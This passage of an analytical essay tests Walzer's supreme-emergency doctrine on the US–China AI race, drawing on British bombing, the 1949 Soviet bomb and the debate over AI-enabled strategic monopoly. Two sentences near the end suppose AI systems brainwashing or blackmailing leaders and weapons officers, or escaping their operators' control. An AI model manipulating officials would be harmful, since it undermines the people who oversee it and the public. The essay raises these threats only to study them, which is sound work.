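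In August 1941 the Butt Report, a Cabinet Office study, found that only one in five of the British bombers sent out dropped its bombs within five miles of the target, an area of almost 80 square miles. Over the Ruhr it was one in ten.

Under the doctrine of double effect, soldiers may cause civilian deaths that they foresee but do not intend, if they are aiming at a military target and the harm is proportionate. Some British officers wanted to keep to this doctrine and treat civilian deaths as a by-product of attacks on factories. Walzer thinks that nobody who had seen these figures could honestly describe the deaths that way, because the factory was the one thing likely to escape damage. If Britain was going to bomb Germany, it had to plan for the destruction that its crews could cause.

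The orders changed in stages, and the most sweeping ones came late.

| Date | State of the war | British bombing policy |
|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | France defeated | Crews must identify a target and aim at it |
| November 1940 | German bombers have just burned Coventry | Crews are to aim at the centre of a city |
| February 1942 | Germany at war with the Soviet Union and the United States | Industrial cities become the main target, with built-up areas as the aiming points |
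| July 1942 | Churchill says there are now other ways to win | City raids continue and grow |
| February 1945 | The war almost won | Bombers destroy Dresden |

Churchill told the public that the raids were retaliation for the German bombing of London. Walzer dismisses that reason, and notes that people who had been bombed were less keen on reprisals than those who had not. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in some rural northern areas wanted reprisals, compared with 45 percent in central London.

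Walzer takes the military reason for bombing German cities seriously. If Britain's chances of eventually defeating Germany would have been much worse without the raids, then the more certain a German victory looked, the easier it was to justify them. Walzer doesn't put numbers on these chances and doubts that anyone could. In his view, the bombing was justified because the danger was both very close and very terrible.

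By July 1942 this reasoning no longer held. Churchill wrote that bombing had been the answer when Britain was fighting alone, but that Russian victories and American help had opened "other possibilities". Walzer concludes that the attacks on cities should have stopped then. From then on, defenders of the bombing argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer replies that winning sooner or with fewer deaths is not a matter of supreme emergency. By his figures, the campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and the great majority died after the emergency had passed. He puts the Dresden death toll at about 100,000, but a commission of historians has since put it at 25,000 at most.

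The bombers were also becoming more destructive just as the justification for bombing cities ended. *The Offensive at Risk*, part of an official Government of Canada history of its airmen, says that Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, chose to attack Lübeck in March 1942 because it was easy to find and its old timbered houses would burn. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged nearly 2,000 more, over 90 percent of them homes. A month later, four raids on Rostock destroyed 70 percent of the old town, but the city's aircraft factory was back at full production within three days.

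British studies of German raids on Hull and Birmingham had found no panic and production losses of no more than 5 percent, but Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, still argued that making German workers homeless would cripple Germany. So in the period when Walzer thinks Britain could justify bombing cities, its crews could barely hit a city, and there was already good evidence that the bombing would not work.

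### Whether Britain met the test

Nathanson denies that Britain met the narrow standard, and Primoratz is willing to drop Britain as an example. Britain might have lost its independence and suffered a brutal occupation, but the Nazis did not have the same plans for the British as for Jews and Slavs.

Walzer can answer that Britain was also defending other countries, since it was the last serious obstacle to Nazi rule over most of Europe. Primoratz accepts that such rule would have meant the extermination of some peoples and something very like slavery for others. If a state may respond to an emergency that threatens its neighbours, Britain's own fate matters less to the argument. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the "free world" supports a similar argument. He could concede that the United States would survive in some form if China led in AI, and still argue that smaller democracies would not.

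Bellamy accepts that Britain was "undoubtedly" in a supreme emergency, but disagrees with Walzer that this forced it to bomb civilians. Britain had help from Australia, Canada and India, so it wasn't really alone. And the RAF's leaders had believed in attacking civilian morale since 1918, long before Hitler was a threat. In the early 1930s an RAF officer named John Slessor had proposed using aircraft against the enemy's supply lines and in support of the army. If his superiors had listened, ministers would have had more choices in 1940. Bellamy adds that Britain escaped invasion because the German air force failed to win control of the sky, and that burning German cities played no part.

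Cox gives some evidence for this. Bomber Command's one marked success in those years was sinking ten to twelve percent of the barges Germany had gathered for an invasion, which were a lawful target. But he also explains why ministers felt trapped. Changing British strategy would have taken years, and in July 1941 the chiefs of staff believed the army could not return to Europe until bombing had wrecked Germany's economy and morale. So Bellamy is more persuasive about the planners of the 1930s than about the ministers who inherited their air force.

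His argument matters for AI because a government can also create its own lack of alternatives. If the United States spent years preparing only to win a race, and neglected defences and agreements that might limit the damage of losing, it could one day have no other choice. That would satisfy part of the imminence condition, but the government would bear much of the blame.

None of these critics thinks Walzer exaggerates what a Nazi victory would have meant. They argue about whether Britain was the intended victim and whether it chose the right response. Nazi Germany therefore remains a good standard for judging the nature condition, even for people who reject Walzer's verdict on the bombing.

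### What Nazi Germany did, and why Japan fell short

Walzer is most precise about Nazism when he discusses how wars should end. He argues that a state that defeats an aggressor must normally stop there and negotiate. It may conquer and rebuild the enemy state only if the aggressor threatens the deepest values of international society and the threat is "inherent in the very nature of the regime". He calls aggression "the least of Hitler's crimes" and thinks Germany met this standard because it was carrying out a program of "extermination, exile, and political dismemberment".

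A hostile ideology alone would not have satisfied the nature condition. A nineteenth-century English jurist proposed that no state may have a government founded on hostility to other governments. Walzer thinks this proposal is dangerous because nobody can tell when a regime will act on what it professes. He describes the Nazis as "actively hostile to the very existence of entire peoples" and reserves the right of conquest for enemies of that kind. He also denies that authoritarian states are more likely than democracies to start wars, citing the record of democracies since Athens. So calling a rival authoritarian does little to satisfy the condition, and a defender of the emergency claim has to say what the regime does.

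When Walzer points to "the historical experience of Nazi rule", he relies on what everyone learned after the summer of 1940. The extermination camps did not exist then, and the mass shootings of Jews in the Soviet Union were a year away. This somewhat helps the case for treating a rival's AI lead as an emergency, because a people that waits for proof of extermination may wait too long. But the British in 1940 could judge the Nazi regime by what it had already done, rather than only by a theory about it. Germany had conquered seven countries in ten months, had murdered many thousands of Poles and Jews, and was bombing British cities by the end of the summer.

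Walzer describes Japan's rulers, by contrast, as engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion", even though Japan had attacked its neighbours and the United States and its armies had committed terrible crimes. The Allies needed to defeat Japan but not to overthrow its government, so they should not have demanded unconditional surrender.

Walzer rejects the argument that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was justified because it prevented an invasion in which far more people would have died. In 1940, he points out, the danger came from the enemy. If Britain did not bomb, Germany might win and slaughter its opponents. In 1945 the Americans were threatening the slaughter themselves. They would either use the atomic bomb or invade Japan and go on burning its cities, as they had burned Tokyo in March, killing about 100,000 people. They could have avoided that choice by offering terms.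 Walzer says that they owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation", and that dropping the bomb without one was a double crime.

Nathanson finds the distinction between the two regimes arbitrary, because Japanese atrocities were also systematic and on a huge scale, and an honest account of them is as horrifying as an account of Nazi ones. He is right that the two were comparably cruel, and Walzer's phrase about ordinary expansion is a very poor description of a war in which millions of Chinese people died. Walzer's verdict is easier to defend if it concerns only the danger to the United States in 1945, which was slight. The people of Nanjing, where Japanese troops carried out a massacre in 1937, faced a danger as bad as anything Walzer describes.

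A regime can therefore be an ordinary enemy to one country and a mortal danger to another. People who claim an emergency often blur this difference by referring to "free nations" in general. A Chinese lead in AI might pose a danger to Taiwan that it does not pose to the United States.

### China under the Communist Party

**Wars of conquest.** China last launched a full-scale attack on another country in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew after about a month. Nonzero, an opinion newsletter, emphasised this in early 2026 and listed the many countries the United States has attacked since. China's navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988, and twenty Indian soldiers died in a border fight with Chinese troops in 2020, but these clashes were tiny compared with what Germany had done by mid-1940. A sceptic can fairly say that China avoided major wars because it was weak or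 because the United States deterred it, and that a decisive advantage in AI would remove both reasons. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how China would change.

**Extermination and the treatment of minorities.** No official body has accused China of planning to exterminate a foreign people. The most serious findings concern Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It found credible evidence of torture and forced birth control, but did not use the word "genocide". The US State Department had determined in January 2021 that China was committing both genocide and crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects these accusations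 and describes its policy as job training and counter-terrorism.

The two findings differ less than they seem to. Under international law, genocide does not require killing and can include measures intended to prevent births within a group. An unofficial tribunal in London found genocide on that ground alone in December 2021, and its chairman said there was no evidence of mass killing. The Uyghurs might reasonably say that they face the loss of what Walzer calls their "ongoingness" as a community. But they already live under the party's rule, and its policy in Xinjiang aims to absorb them into a Chinese nation, whereas Nazi Germany crossed borders to find the people it meant to kill. To argue that Americans or Europeans face the same danger, a defender of the emergency claim needs a reason to think the party would do in other countries what it does in Xinjiang.

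**Stated aims abroad.** *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) makes the best available case that the danger comes from the nature of the regime. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, argues that the Chinese Communist Party defines its core interests as sovereignty, security and development, and sets no limit on what these include. Protecting its security means stopping outsiders from undermining its legitimacy, which he thinks "cannot coexist with a U.S.-led international order". Because the party tolerates no independent centre of power, it can make any Chinese company serve the state.

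If this is right, the threat is inherent in the regime in the way that Walzer's argument about Nazism requires. But Remler is mainly concerned with military competition, cyberattacks, espionage, censorship and dependence on Chinese technology. The party's proposals for international AI governance are organised around state sovereignty, which Remler regards as an extension of the party's control at home. That principle protects dictators, and China might drop it when convenient. Even so, it differs from Hitler's stated aims, which from the start were to take land in Eastern Europe and to remove or enslave the people living there.

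The emergency claim is strongest in the case of Taiwan. China claims the island, has never ruled out taking it by force, and passed a law in 2005 that provides for "non-peaceful means". A conquest would end self-government for more than 20 million people. In 2022 China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said on French television that the Taiwanese would need re-education after unification. Given China's record in Xinjiang, they have good reason to fear repression that goes well beyond the loss of self-government.

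On the broadest reading of Walzer, a supreme emergency threatens the survival and freedom of a political community. A Chinese lead in AI that made Taiwan indefensible would pose that kind of threat. Primoratz's stricter standard would require evidence that Beijing meant to kill or expel the population, and an ambassador's remark about schooling falls far short of that. On either standard, the community in danger would be Taiwan, and other states could help it under the ordinary rules about resisting aggression, which do not require a supreme emergency.

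By these measures, China is far less bad than Nazi Germany, and its conduct abroad is less bad than imperial Japan's was. Its treatment of the Uyghurs is still bad enough that nobody should call its government ordinary. The emergency claim would fail if it depended only on the regime's character, judged by what the regime is now doing to other peoples.

### What a regime does and what it could do

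In 2006 Walzer added a preface to his book in response to the Iraq war of 2003. The Bush administration had argued that Saddam Hussein's government was inherently aggressive and murderous and would repeat what it had done before. Walzer agreed that some regimes are evil, but not that this alone is a just cause for war. He took the phrase "the evil that men do" to mean the evil they are doing now. For a dictatorship that could carry out massacres but is not doing so, he recommended containment rather than war.

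Walzer was just as firm about comparisons with Hitler. When American officials compared Saddam to Hitler during the Gulf War of 1991, he concluded that the comparison was "propaganda and nothing more", because they then left Saddam in power. Nobody who believed the comparison would have done so, since the Allies had found a negotiated peace with Hitler unthinkable.

The same check works on the emergency claim. In the 2020s the United States sold China soybeans and some advanced chips, bought its manufactured goods, and sent presidents to meet its leader. A government that believed China was another Third Reich would not behave like this, though it might be wrong about China. Aschenbrenner himself proposes a deal with Beijing that is sensible to offer a rival, but no Allied leader could have offered Hitler anything like it in 1942.

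The preface is about when a state may start a war, so it does not settle the matter. The emergency claim is only that a danger of a certain kind exists, and a danger can be real before anyone has a right to attack its source. Even so, Walzer's reason for distinguishing acts from capacities applies to both questions. Many governments could commit terrible crimes, and frightened people easily believe that one they dislike will. But outsiders can observe what a regime is actually doing.

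### Whether power can stand in for character

Defenders of the emergency claim can reasonably reply that superintelligence might allow conquest with few losses. Conquering Europe took Germany millions of soldiers and enormous losses, which only a fanatical government would have accepted. A government of ordinary ambition would never send a million men to die for control of its neighbours, but it might take that control if it could do so by disabling their weapons overnight. The victims would have no army left to resist with and perhaps no prospect of liberation. On this view, a regime's character mattered so much in 1940 because power was limited, and a much less murderous regime could be just as dangerous if that limit were removed.

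Some of Walzer's writing supports this. In his chapter on nuclear deterrence, he says that it is "not tolerable" for new technology to put any nation "at the mercy of a great power willing to menace the world". He explains that the argument for deterrence requires only that surrender would mean losing values central to a nation's independence. It does not depend on believing that Stalinism was a great evil, although he finds that belief highly plausible. He adds that in ordinary wars a disadvantage is partial and a country can find ways to compensate, but against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons the disadvantage is "absolute" and self-defence is impossible. He also writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition".

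He says elsewhere that nations have a right not to be "blotted out", by which he means "deprived forever of sovereignty and freedom". A bloodless conquest that never ended would violate that right. These passages show that he thought threats other than a second Hitler could put a nation in mortal danger. A decisive lead in AI might even be worse than a nuclear threat in one respect. A country facing nuclear weapons can build its own and threaten to retaliate, but a country whose rival had a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, have no effective threat to make.

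Still, Walzer gives some weight to a state's character. The great power in his sentence is *willing* to menace the world, and the enemy who makes self-defence impossible is one "actually willing to use the bomb". In his preface he observes that nobody ever thought of France's weapons of mass destruction as a reason for war. A French arsenal could kill as many people as a hostile one of the same size. The relevant difference is some evidence that the owner would use its power against others, which can fall well short of proving a plan for genocide. China's threats against Taiwan are evidence of this kind, and France has made no comparable threat.

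Walzer's permanent emergency was the nuclear confrontation, and he says its greatest danger was the total destruction of both sides, "and possibly of everyone else too". He doubts that anyone really preferred a nuclear holocaust to the expansion of Soviet power. So he did not treat foreign domination as equal to extermination, even with a Stalinist rival at the height of the Cold War. Unlike a nuclear weapon used against a city, an AI system that disabled a country's defences need not kill anyone. The harm that followed would depend mostly on the character and aims of the regime that controlled it.

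The argument from power also applies to democracies. If an overwhelming advantage is enough to create a supreme emergency whoever holds it, an American lead creates one for China and for smaller countries that have reason to fear either country. Nonzero points out that the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and invaded Venezuela in January 2026, and asks whether an impartial observer would expect China to do more harm with unchallenged power. Many people would say yes, because American voters and courts can still restrain a president, but that answer again depends on the character of the state. On its own, the argument from power supports preventing anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, but gives no particular reason to make sure that the United States gains one first.

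The fairest way to combine the two is to require less proof of malice under the nature condition when the power is greater. In 1940 the regime was known to be murderous, and the main uncertainty was whether it would win. A rival with advanced AI might have more power than Hitler had, but how it would use that power is uncertain. Walzer lets leaders act without certainty, but only if their perception of the danger is not "hysterical or self-serving". A defender would therefore need good reasons to believe that the lead would make resistance impossible, and that the party would use it at least to end the self-government of other nations. The first is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist, and the only good evidence for the second concerns Taiwan.

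In the nuclear case, Walzer reluctantly defends only having a deterrent of one's own, and he would prefer mutual disarmament. By analogy, fear of a rival's AI might justify building systems that could match or neutralise it. But a state may build such systems without claiming that it faces a supreme emergency, just as it may build tanks or train codebreakers.

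## The end of the American nuclear monopoly in 1949: losing primacy and losing survival

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending a four-year American monopoly. American officials had dreaded this since 1945, and a few of them wanted to go to war to prevent it. They reasoned, much as defenders of the emergency claim do about AI, that a hostile dictatorship was about to acquire a weapon against which there was no defence, and that the United States would never again be so strong relative to its enemy. The United States did not go to war, so we can compare what people feared with what the country lost.

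A state loses primacy when it is no longer the most powerful state, but survival here means continuing to exist as a self-governing community. People who warn about a rival's lead often treat losing primacy as if it meant not surviving.

### Fears of a Soviet bomb

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, writes that American planners expected the next war to be total. One of them, George Lincoln, compared it to Armageddon. They also believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army Staff's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. A month later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, worried that such an attack would leave no time to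 convert American industry to war production.

In December 1947, the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, headed by MIT president Karl Compton, gave the gravest warning. It reported that atomic bombs, used together with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". A danger like that would meet Walzer's nature condition on almost any reading. But the board was describing what such weapons could do in anyone's hands, not whether the Soviet Union would use them that way. Military studies of the time projected that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war with the United States for several years.

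### The argument for striking first

The board concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that Americans should revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". This was an argument for preventive war, a war to forestall a danger that may arise later. When the Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman, they bracketed the paragraphs on preventive war for his careful consideration. They acknowledged that the decision was political, but they did not argue against the idea. In a covering letter, James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, wrote about new laws that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally comes after an attack, and Gentile thinks Forrestal was hedging.

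General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, was blunter. In a report on the air war against Japan, he had argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". On this view, destroying the force first is self-defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a largely atomic preventive war in a classified memo. In a speech in Boston in August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, also proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

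One problem with Anderson's definition is that a Soviet general who read American war plans could have used it to justify attacking first. By 1948 the United States had drawn up several plans for destroying Soviet industry with atomic bombs. The deadline for acting also shifted. It was supposed to be the moment the Soviet Union got the bomb, but Anderson and Matthews were still making their case a year later, presumably because the Soviet arsenal was small.

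The United States also could not count on a first strike to win a war, even while it had the world's only atomic bombs. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but do little to weaken the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that many officers had favoured preventive war and that he thought it foolish, since "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns that the memoirs make the period look more settled than it was. Planners in the late 1940s were mostly preparing to win a war and saw any deterrent effect of their bombs as an added benefit. Even so, preventive war never became official policy.

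### Why NSC 68 rejected war

After the Soviet test, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Paul Nitze, who ran his policy planning staff, to rethink American strategy. Nitze's team wrote its report, *NSC 68*, between February and April 1950. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. *NSC 68* predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be capable of a heavy surprise atomic attack, which could do enough damage to "greatly reduce" the American superiority in economic potential.

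The team considered four courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the free world's strength. It recommended the build-up. It rejected war partly because an atomic offensive would probably not make the Soviet government give in. The Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the free societies there would be among the casualties. A surprise attack would also be repugnant to many Americans. The team did want the country to be ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was on its way, but that is preemption and needs a different justification.

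NSC 68's argument against isolation is the best case made in 1950 that losing primacy leads to losing survival. It warned that if American strength kept declining relative to Soviet strength, allies would lose confidence and drift towards neutrality. The Soviet Union would then dominate most of Europe and Asia, probably without fighting, and would control far greater resources than the United States. Americans would have to capitulate or fight alone. Some would accept peace on Soviet terms, while others would try to save the country by creating a "regimented system" at home.

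Each step in this argument is plausible, but the decline would take years and the United States could respond at every stage. That is why Nitze's team could recommend spending more money instead of going to war. Since the country did spend more, especially after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, nobody can say whether the decline would otherwise have happened. A defender of the emergency claim would answer that AI could compress those years into months. The argument then depends on how fast a lead turns into power, and Nitze's team had no reason to think that a lead in atomic weapons would do so that quickly.

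### What the United States lost

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, and over the next decade or so its cities became vulnerable to Soviet nuclear attack. It could no longer threaten the Soviet Union with atomic attack without risking one in return. Nitze expected the bomb to give the Soviet Union "great coercive power" in peacetime, and Soviet leaders tried to use that power. From 1958 Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, but they stayed. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States. Throughout this time the United States kept its constitution, its territory, most of its alliances and the world's largest economy.

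Americans did face a new danger. After the 1950s a war could have destroyed the country within hours, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to causing one. The danger arose because each side could now destroy the other, not because the United States was behind. In 1962 it was far ahead in numbers of weapons.

In 1949 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States, whereas the emergency claim is about a rival that pulls ahead. A country facing such a rival is better compared to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it had no bomb and its main enemy had already used two. In those years it consolidated its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. NSC 68 conceded that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow.

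The United States did not subjugate the Soviet Union during its monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made. This was partly because it had few bombs and Soviet troops could have taken Western Europe in reply, and partly because the American government did not want such a war. A defender of the emergency claim can fairly respond that neither reason would apply to China with superintelligence, because superintelligence would be a more flexible tool than a few dozen bombs and the Communist Party might have fewer scruples. The case shows only that a lead does not automatically produce domination.

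### Territory, prestige and "ongoingness"

In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer distinguishes threats to a community's "territorial extension or governmental structure or prestige or honour" from threats to its "ongoingness". He argues that only the loss of ongoingness is greater than any we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself" (quoted in Calder's 2005 review of Walzer's *Arguing about War*). Losing the atomic monopoly damaged American security and prestige, but Americans carried on as a community much as before.

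Britain is an even clearer example of a country that lost primacy but survived. Walzer thinks it faced a supreme emergency in 1940, which it survived. Over the next twenty-five years it lost most of its empire and its place among the leading powers, and many British people felt this as a humiliation. But they went on governing themselves and passing on their way of life. If losing primacy were a supreme emergency, Britain would have faced a second one in the 1950s, yet hardly anyone thinks it would have been justified in killing civilians to keep its empire.

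"Governmental structure" is a more surprising entry on the list of lesser losses. Foreign armies replaced the governmental structures of West Germany and Japan after 1945, and both countries are still recognisably German and Japanese. In his 2006 preface Walzer mentions the article on equality between the sexes in the constitution that the Americans imposed on Japan, and observes that the Japanese are free to repeal it. Poland is harder to classify. For four decades it had a communist government that depended on Soviet power, yet in 1989 the Poles, with their language and their church intact, voted that government out. A historian can say that Polish ongoingness survived, but nobody could have known in 1950 that it would. People who worry that AI might make such a regime permanent fear that its subjects would never be able to remove it as the Poles did.

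Calder objects that "community" is a flexible notion and that people will disagree about what threatens one. He asks whether the Israeli settlers whom their own government was about to remove from Gaza in 2005 could have resorted to violence that the ordinary rules forbid, since they plausibly formed a community that eviction would end. Walzer can reply that an emergency also requires a threat of "a far greater immorality" that is close to success and that nothing else will stop. This reply rules out the settlers' case but doesn't clarify what counts as a threat to a community. Nitze's team feared that a retreat into isolation would harm Americans' "belief in ourselves and in our way of life". Someone who thinks that leading the world is part of the American way of life could describe any loss of primacy as a threat to ongoingness, but the British example is a good reason to resist that description.

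### A scale of losses

The harms that people expect from a rival's lead in AI can be put in rough order, from the mildest to the worst.

| Loss | What a Chinese lead in AI might bring | Does it meet the nature condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost markets | Buyers abroad choose Chinese models and robots | No |
| Lost influence | Other governments follow Beijing on technical standards and diplomacy | No |
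| Military inferiority | American forces would probably lose a war near China | Not by itself |
| Coercion | Threats force the United States to change its policies | Only if "survival and freedom" is the standard, and the country has lost the power to refuse |
| Subjugation | Beijing chooses other countries' governments and dictates their laws | Yes for "survival and freedom"; for "ongoingness", if the way of life goes too; for "enslavement", if the rule is harsh enough |
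| Destruction | A people is exterminated | Yes, though one reading requires several peoples to be in danger |

Only the last row meets Primoratz's own standard, which also covers the expulsion of a people from its land. The first three rows are losses of primacy, and most of what American officials have said about losing the AI race describes losses of that kind.

Coercion is the hardest outcome to classify. States routinely coerce each other with tariffs and sanctions as well as weapons, and a country that gives way on one issue can still refuse on the next. Walzer feared that nuclear blackmail would lead to something worse, the loss of independence. A government that had to give up Taiwan under threat would have suffered a serious defeat, but it would have lost its independence if it could never again refuse any demand, even without an invasion.

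### Walzer on deterrence

In his chapter on nuclear deterrence, Walzer explains how a country can face a danger of this kind for decades. He describes deterrence as a guard against both nuclear destruction and blackmail leading to foreign domination. It works by threatening to kill millions of civilians on the other side, and he thinks the threat is immoral even if nobody carries it out. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey had compared it to making motorists drive carefully by tying babies to their bumpers. Walzer replies that the babies would suffer terribly, whereas the hostages of deterrence "lead normal lives", which is why people accept it so easily. He prefers to compare it to a state that prevents murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends, a policy that would be repugnant even if it worked perfectly.

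Walzer still defends deterrence, as a response to a supreme emergency that has become permanent. This stretches the imminence condition. The danger in 1940 was close because Germany was winning, but the nuclear danger is close only in that an attack could come on any day. A defender of the emergency claim might want to use "imminent" in this looser way, but Walzer also says that a supreme emergency "is never a stable position" and that governments must take risks to escape from it when they can.

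Walzer also doesn't make the emergency depend on who is ahead. Any state with a nuclear-armed enemy is in the same position, and its ability to strike back after an attack protects it. A country that came second in AI but kept this ability would be no worse off, in that respect, than it was during the Cold War. Walzer thought almost any strategy would deter a major war as long as both sides had many weapons that were hard to destroy, but he made an exception for "major technological breakthroughs". How far a rival's lead could push the United States from losing primacy toward losing survival depends on whether superintelligence would be such a breakthrough.

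### Two kinds of dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two advantages that a lead in AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals in most contests while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also make those deterrents useless, so the fate of every other country would depend on one government. They compare sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

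A rival with subnuclear dominance could leave a state militarily inferior and subject to some coercion. Only a strategic monopoly would reliably let the rival subjugate a nuclear power, so the emergency claim depends on such a monopoly, at least for the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest much the same routes to one as Aschenbrenner does: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose missile submarines, the tracking of mobile launchers, and better missile defence. They present these as possibilities without estimating their likelihood. They also expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects out of fear that a rival is close to achieving one of them.

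An attacker would have to be almost perfect at destroying submarines to avoid retaliation. Suppose that eight American missile submarines are at sea and that an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all eight is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 percent. That leaves one chance in three that at least one submarine survives, and each carries up to twenty missiles, most of them with several warheads. Even at 99 percent per submarine, the attacker would face about an 8 percent chance of losing many cities. The chances might not be independent, because a new sensor that found one submarine would probably find the others. But a flaw in the sensor, or a decoy that fooled it, could also save all of them.

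### Fearon's case against a strategic monopoly

Fearon makes the fullest argument that a monopoly is unlikely, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would require thousands of steps to go right at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. Even a superintelligent planner would have no test data for estimating the strike's chance of success, and Fearon does not see how the planner could give the state's leaders much confidence that it would work.

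The defender would also respond, often cheaply. It could multiply decoys, or move its launchers by coin flip, which no machine could predict. It could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks and send orders in codes printed on paper. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior. If missile defences became excellent, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Russia's anxiety about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean by itself.

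Fearon uses North Korea to show what a modest arsenal can do. The country has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but can neither safely invade it nor make it stop building weapons. Fearon compares war between great powers before the bomb to wrestling, in which the stronger side wins. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the prize may outbid a stronger opponent.

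The United States would be much harder to disarm than North Korea, and if it were only a few months behind in AI, it could use nearly equivalent systems to protect its forces. Based on what is publicly known, Fearon's position on disarming strikes is the more convincing one. His strongest points are that an attacker would lack information and could not test the strike beforehand, and a more intelligent machine would not solve either problem.

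A defender of the emergency claim can object that a threatened state may not have time to respond. Fearon describes what such a state could do, but governments take years to build new submarines or rewire their command systems, and he accepts that a sudden advantage could matter before they adapt. A second objection is that an AI system could brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or the officers who control its weapons. Fearon isn't sure what could be done about that, and he thinks nuclear deterrence would then be one of the lesser problems. This objection is fair, but if we can assume that a future machine has any power at all, we can't test any policy against it. There is no evidence yet for an emergency claim that depends on mass mind control.

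The third, and most serious, concerns countries without nuclear weapons. Taiwan has no nuclear deterrent of its own, and Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them. Fearon expects AI-guided targeting to help whoever uses it first to seize territory in some places, for example if China tried to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Beijing might well be willing to take greater risks over Taiwan than Washington. Dominance below the nuclear level could therefore be enough to subjugate some democracies while the United States itself remained safe.

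### Turning a lead into power before others copy it

Jacob Stokes argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to find tasks that the systems could do at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and some attempts might fail. He considers five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries, including economic growth, new weapons and influence over information. Another of the five, loss of control over the systems, could leave the leading country worse off. Fearon makes a similar point about factories and armies. A brilliant design for a drone swarm becomes a military force only after thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests and incomplete information.

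Automation could shorten this stage. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who, like Aschenbrenner, think a century of progress in a decade is likely. They also cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Much of this delay would disappear if robots eventually ran the mines and factories as well, but people would have to build those robots first.

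Others would be copying the leader while it did all this. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed its details to Moscow. AI may be easier to steal, since a finished model is a computer file, though the thief would need many chips to run it at scale. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the United States could still act after coming second. Copying would not help against a rival that could win in a few weeks, but Fearon's argument weakens the case for a victory that fast.

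Governments may have trouble judging any of this at the time. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, so two countries might each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. A government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might also be quick to use it in a crisis. In 1950 Nitze's team could at least estimate how many bombs the Soviet Union would have by 1954. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders, in which case a government might not know whether its rival had a lead.

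## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and the fear of permanent authoritarian rule

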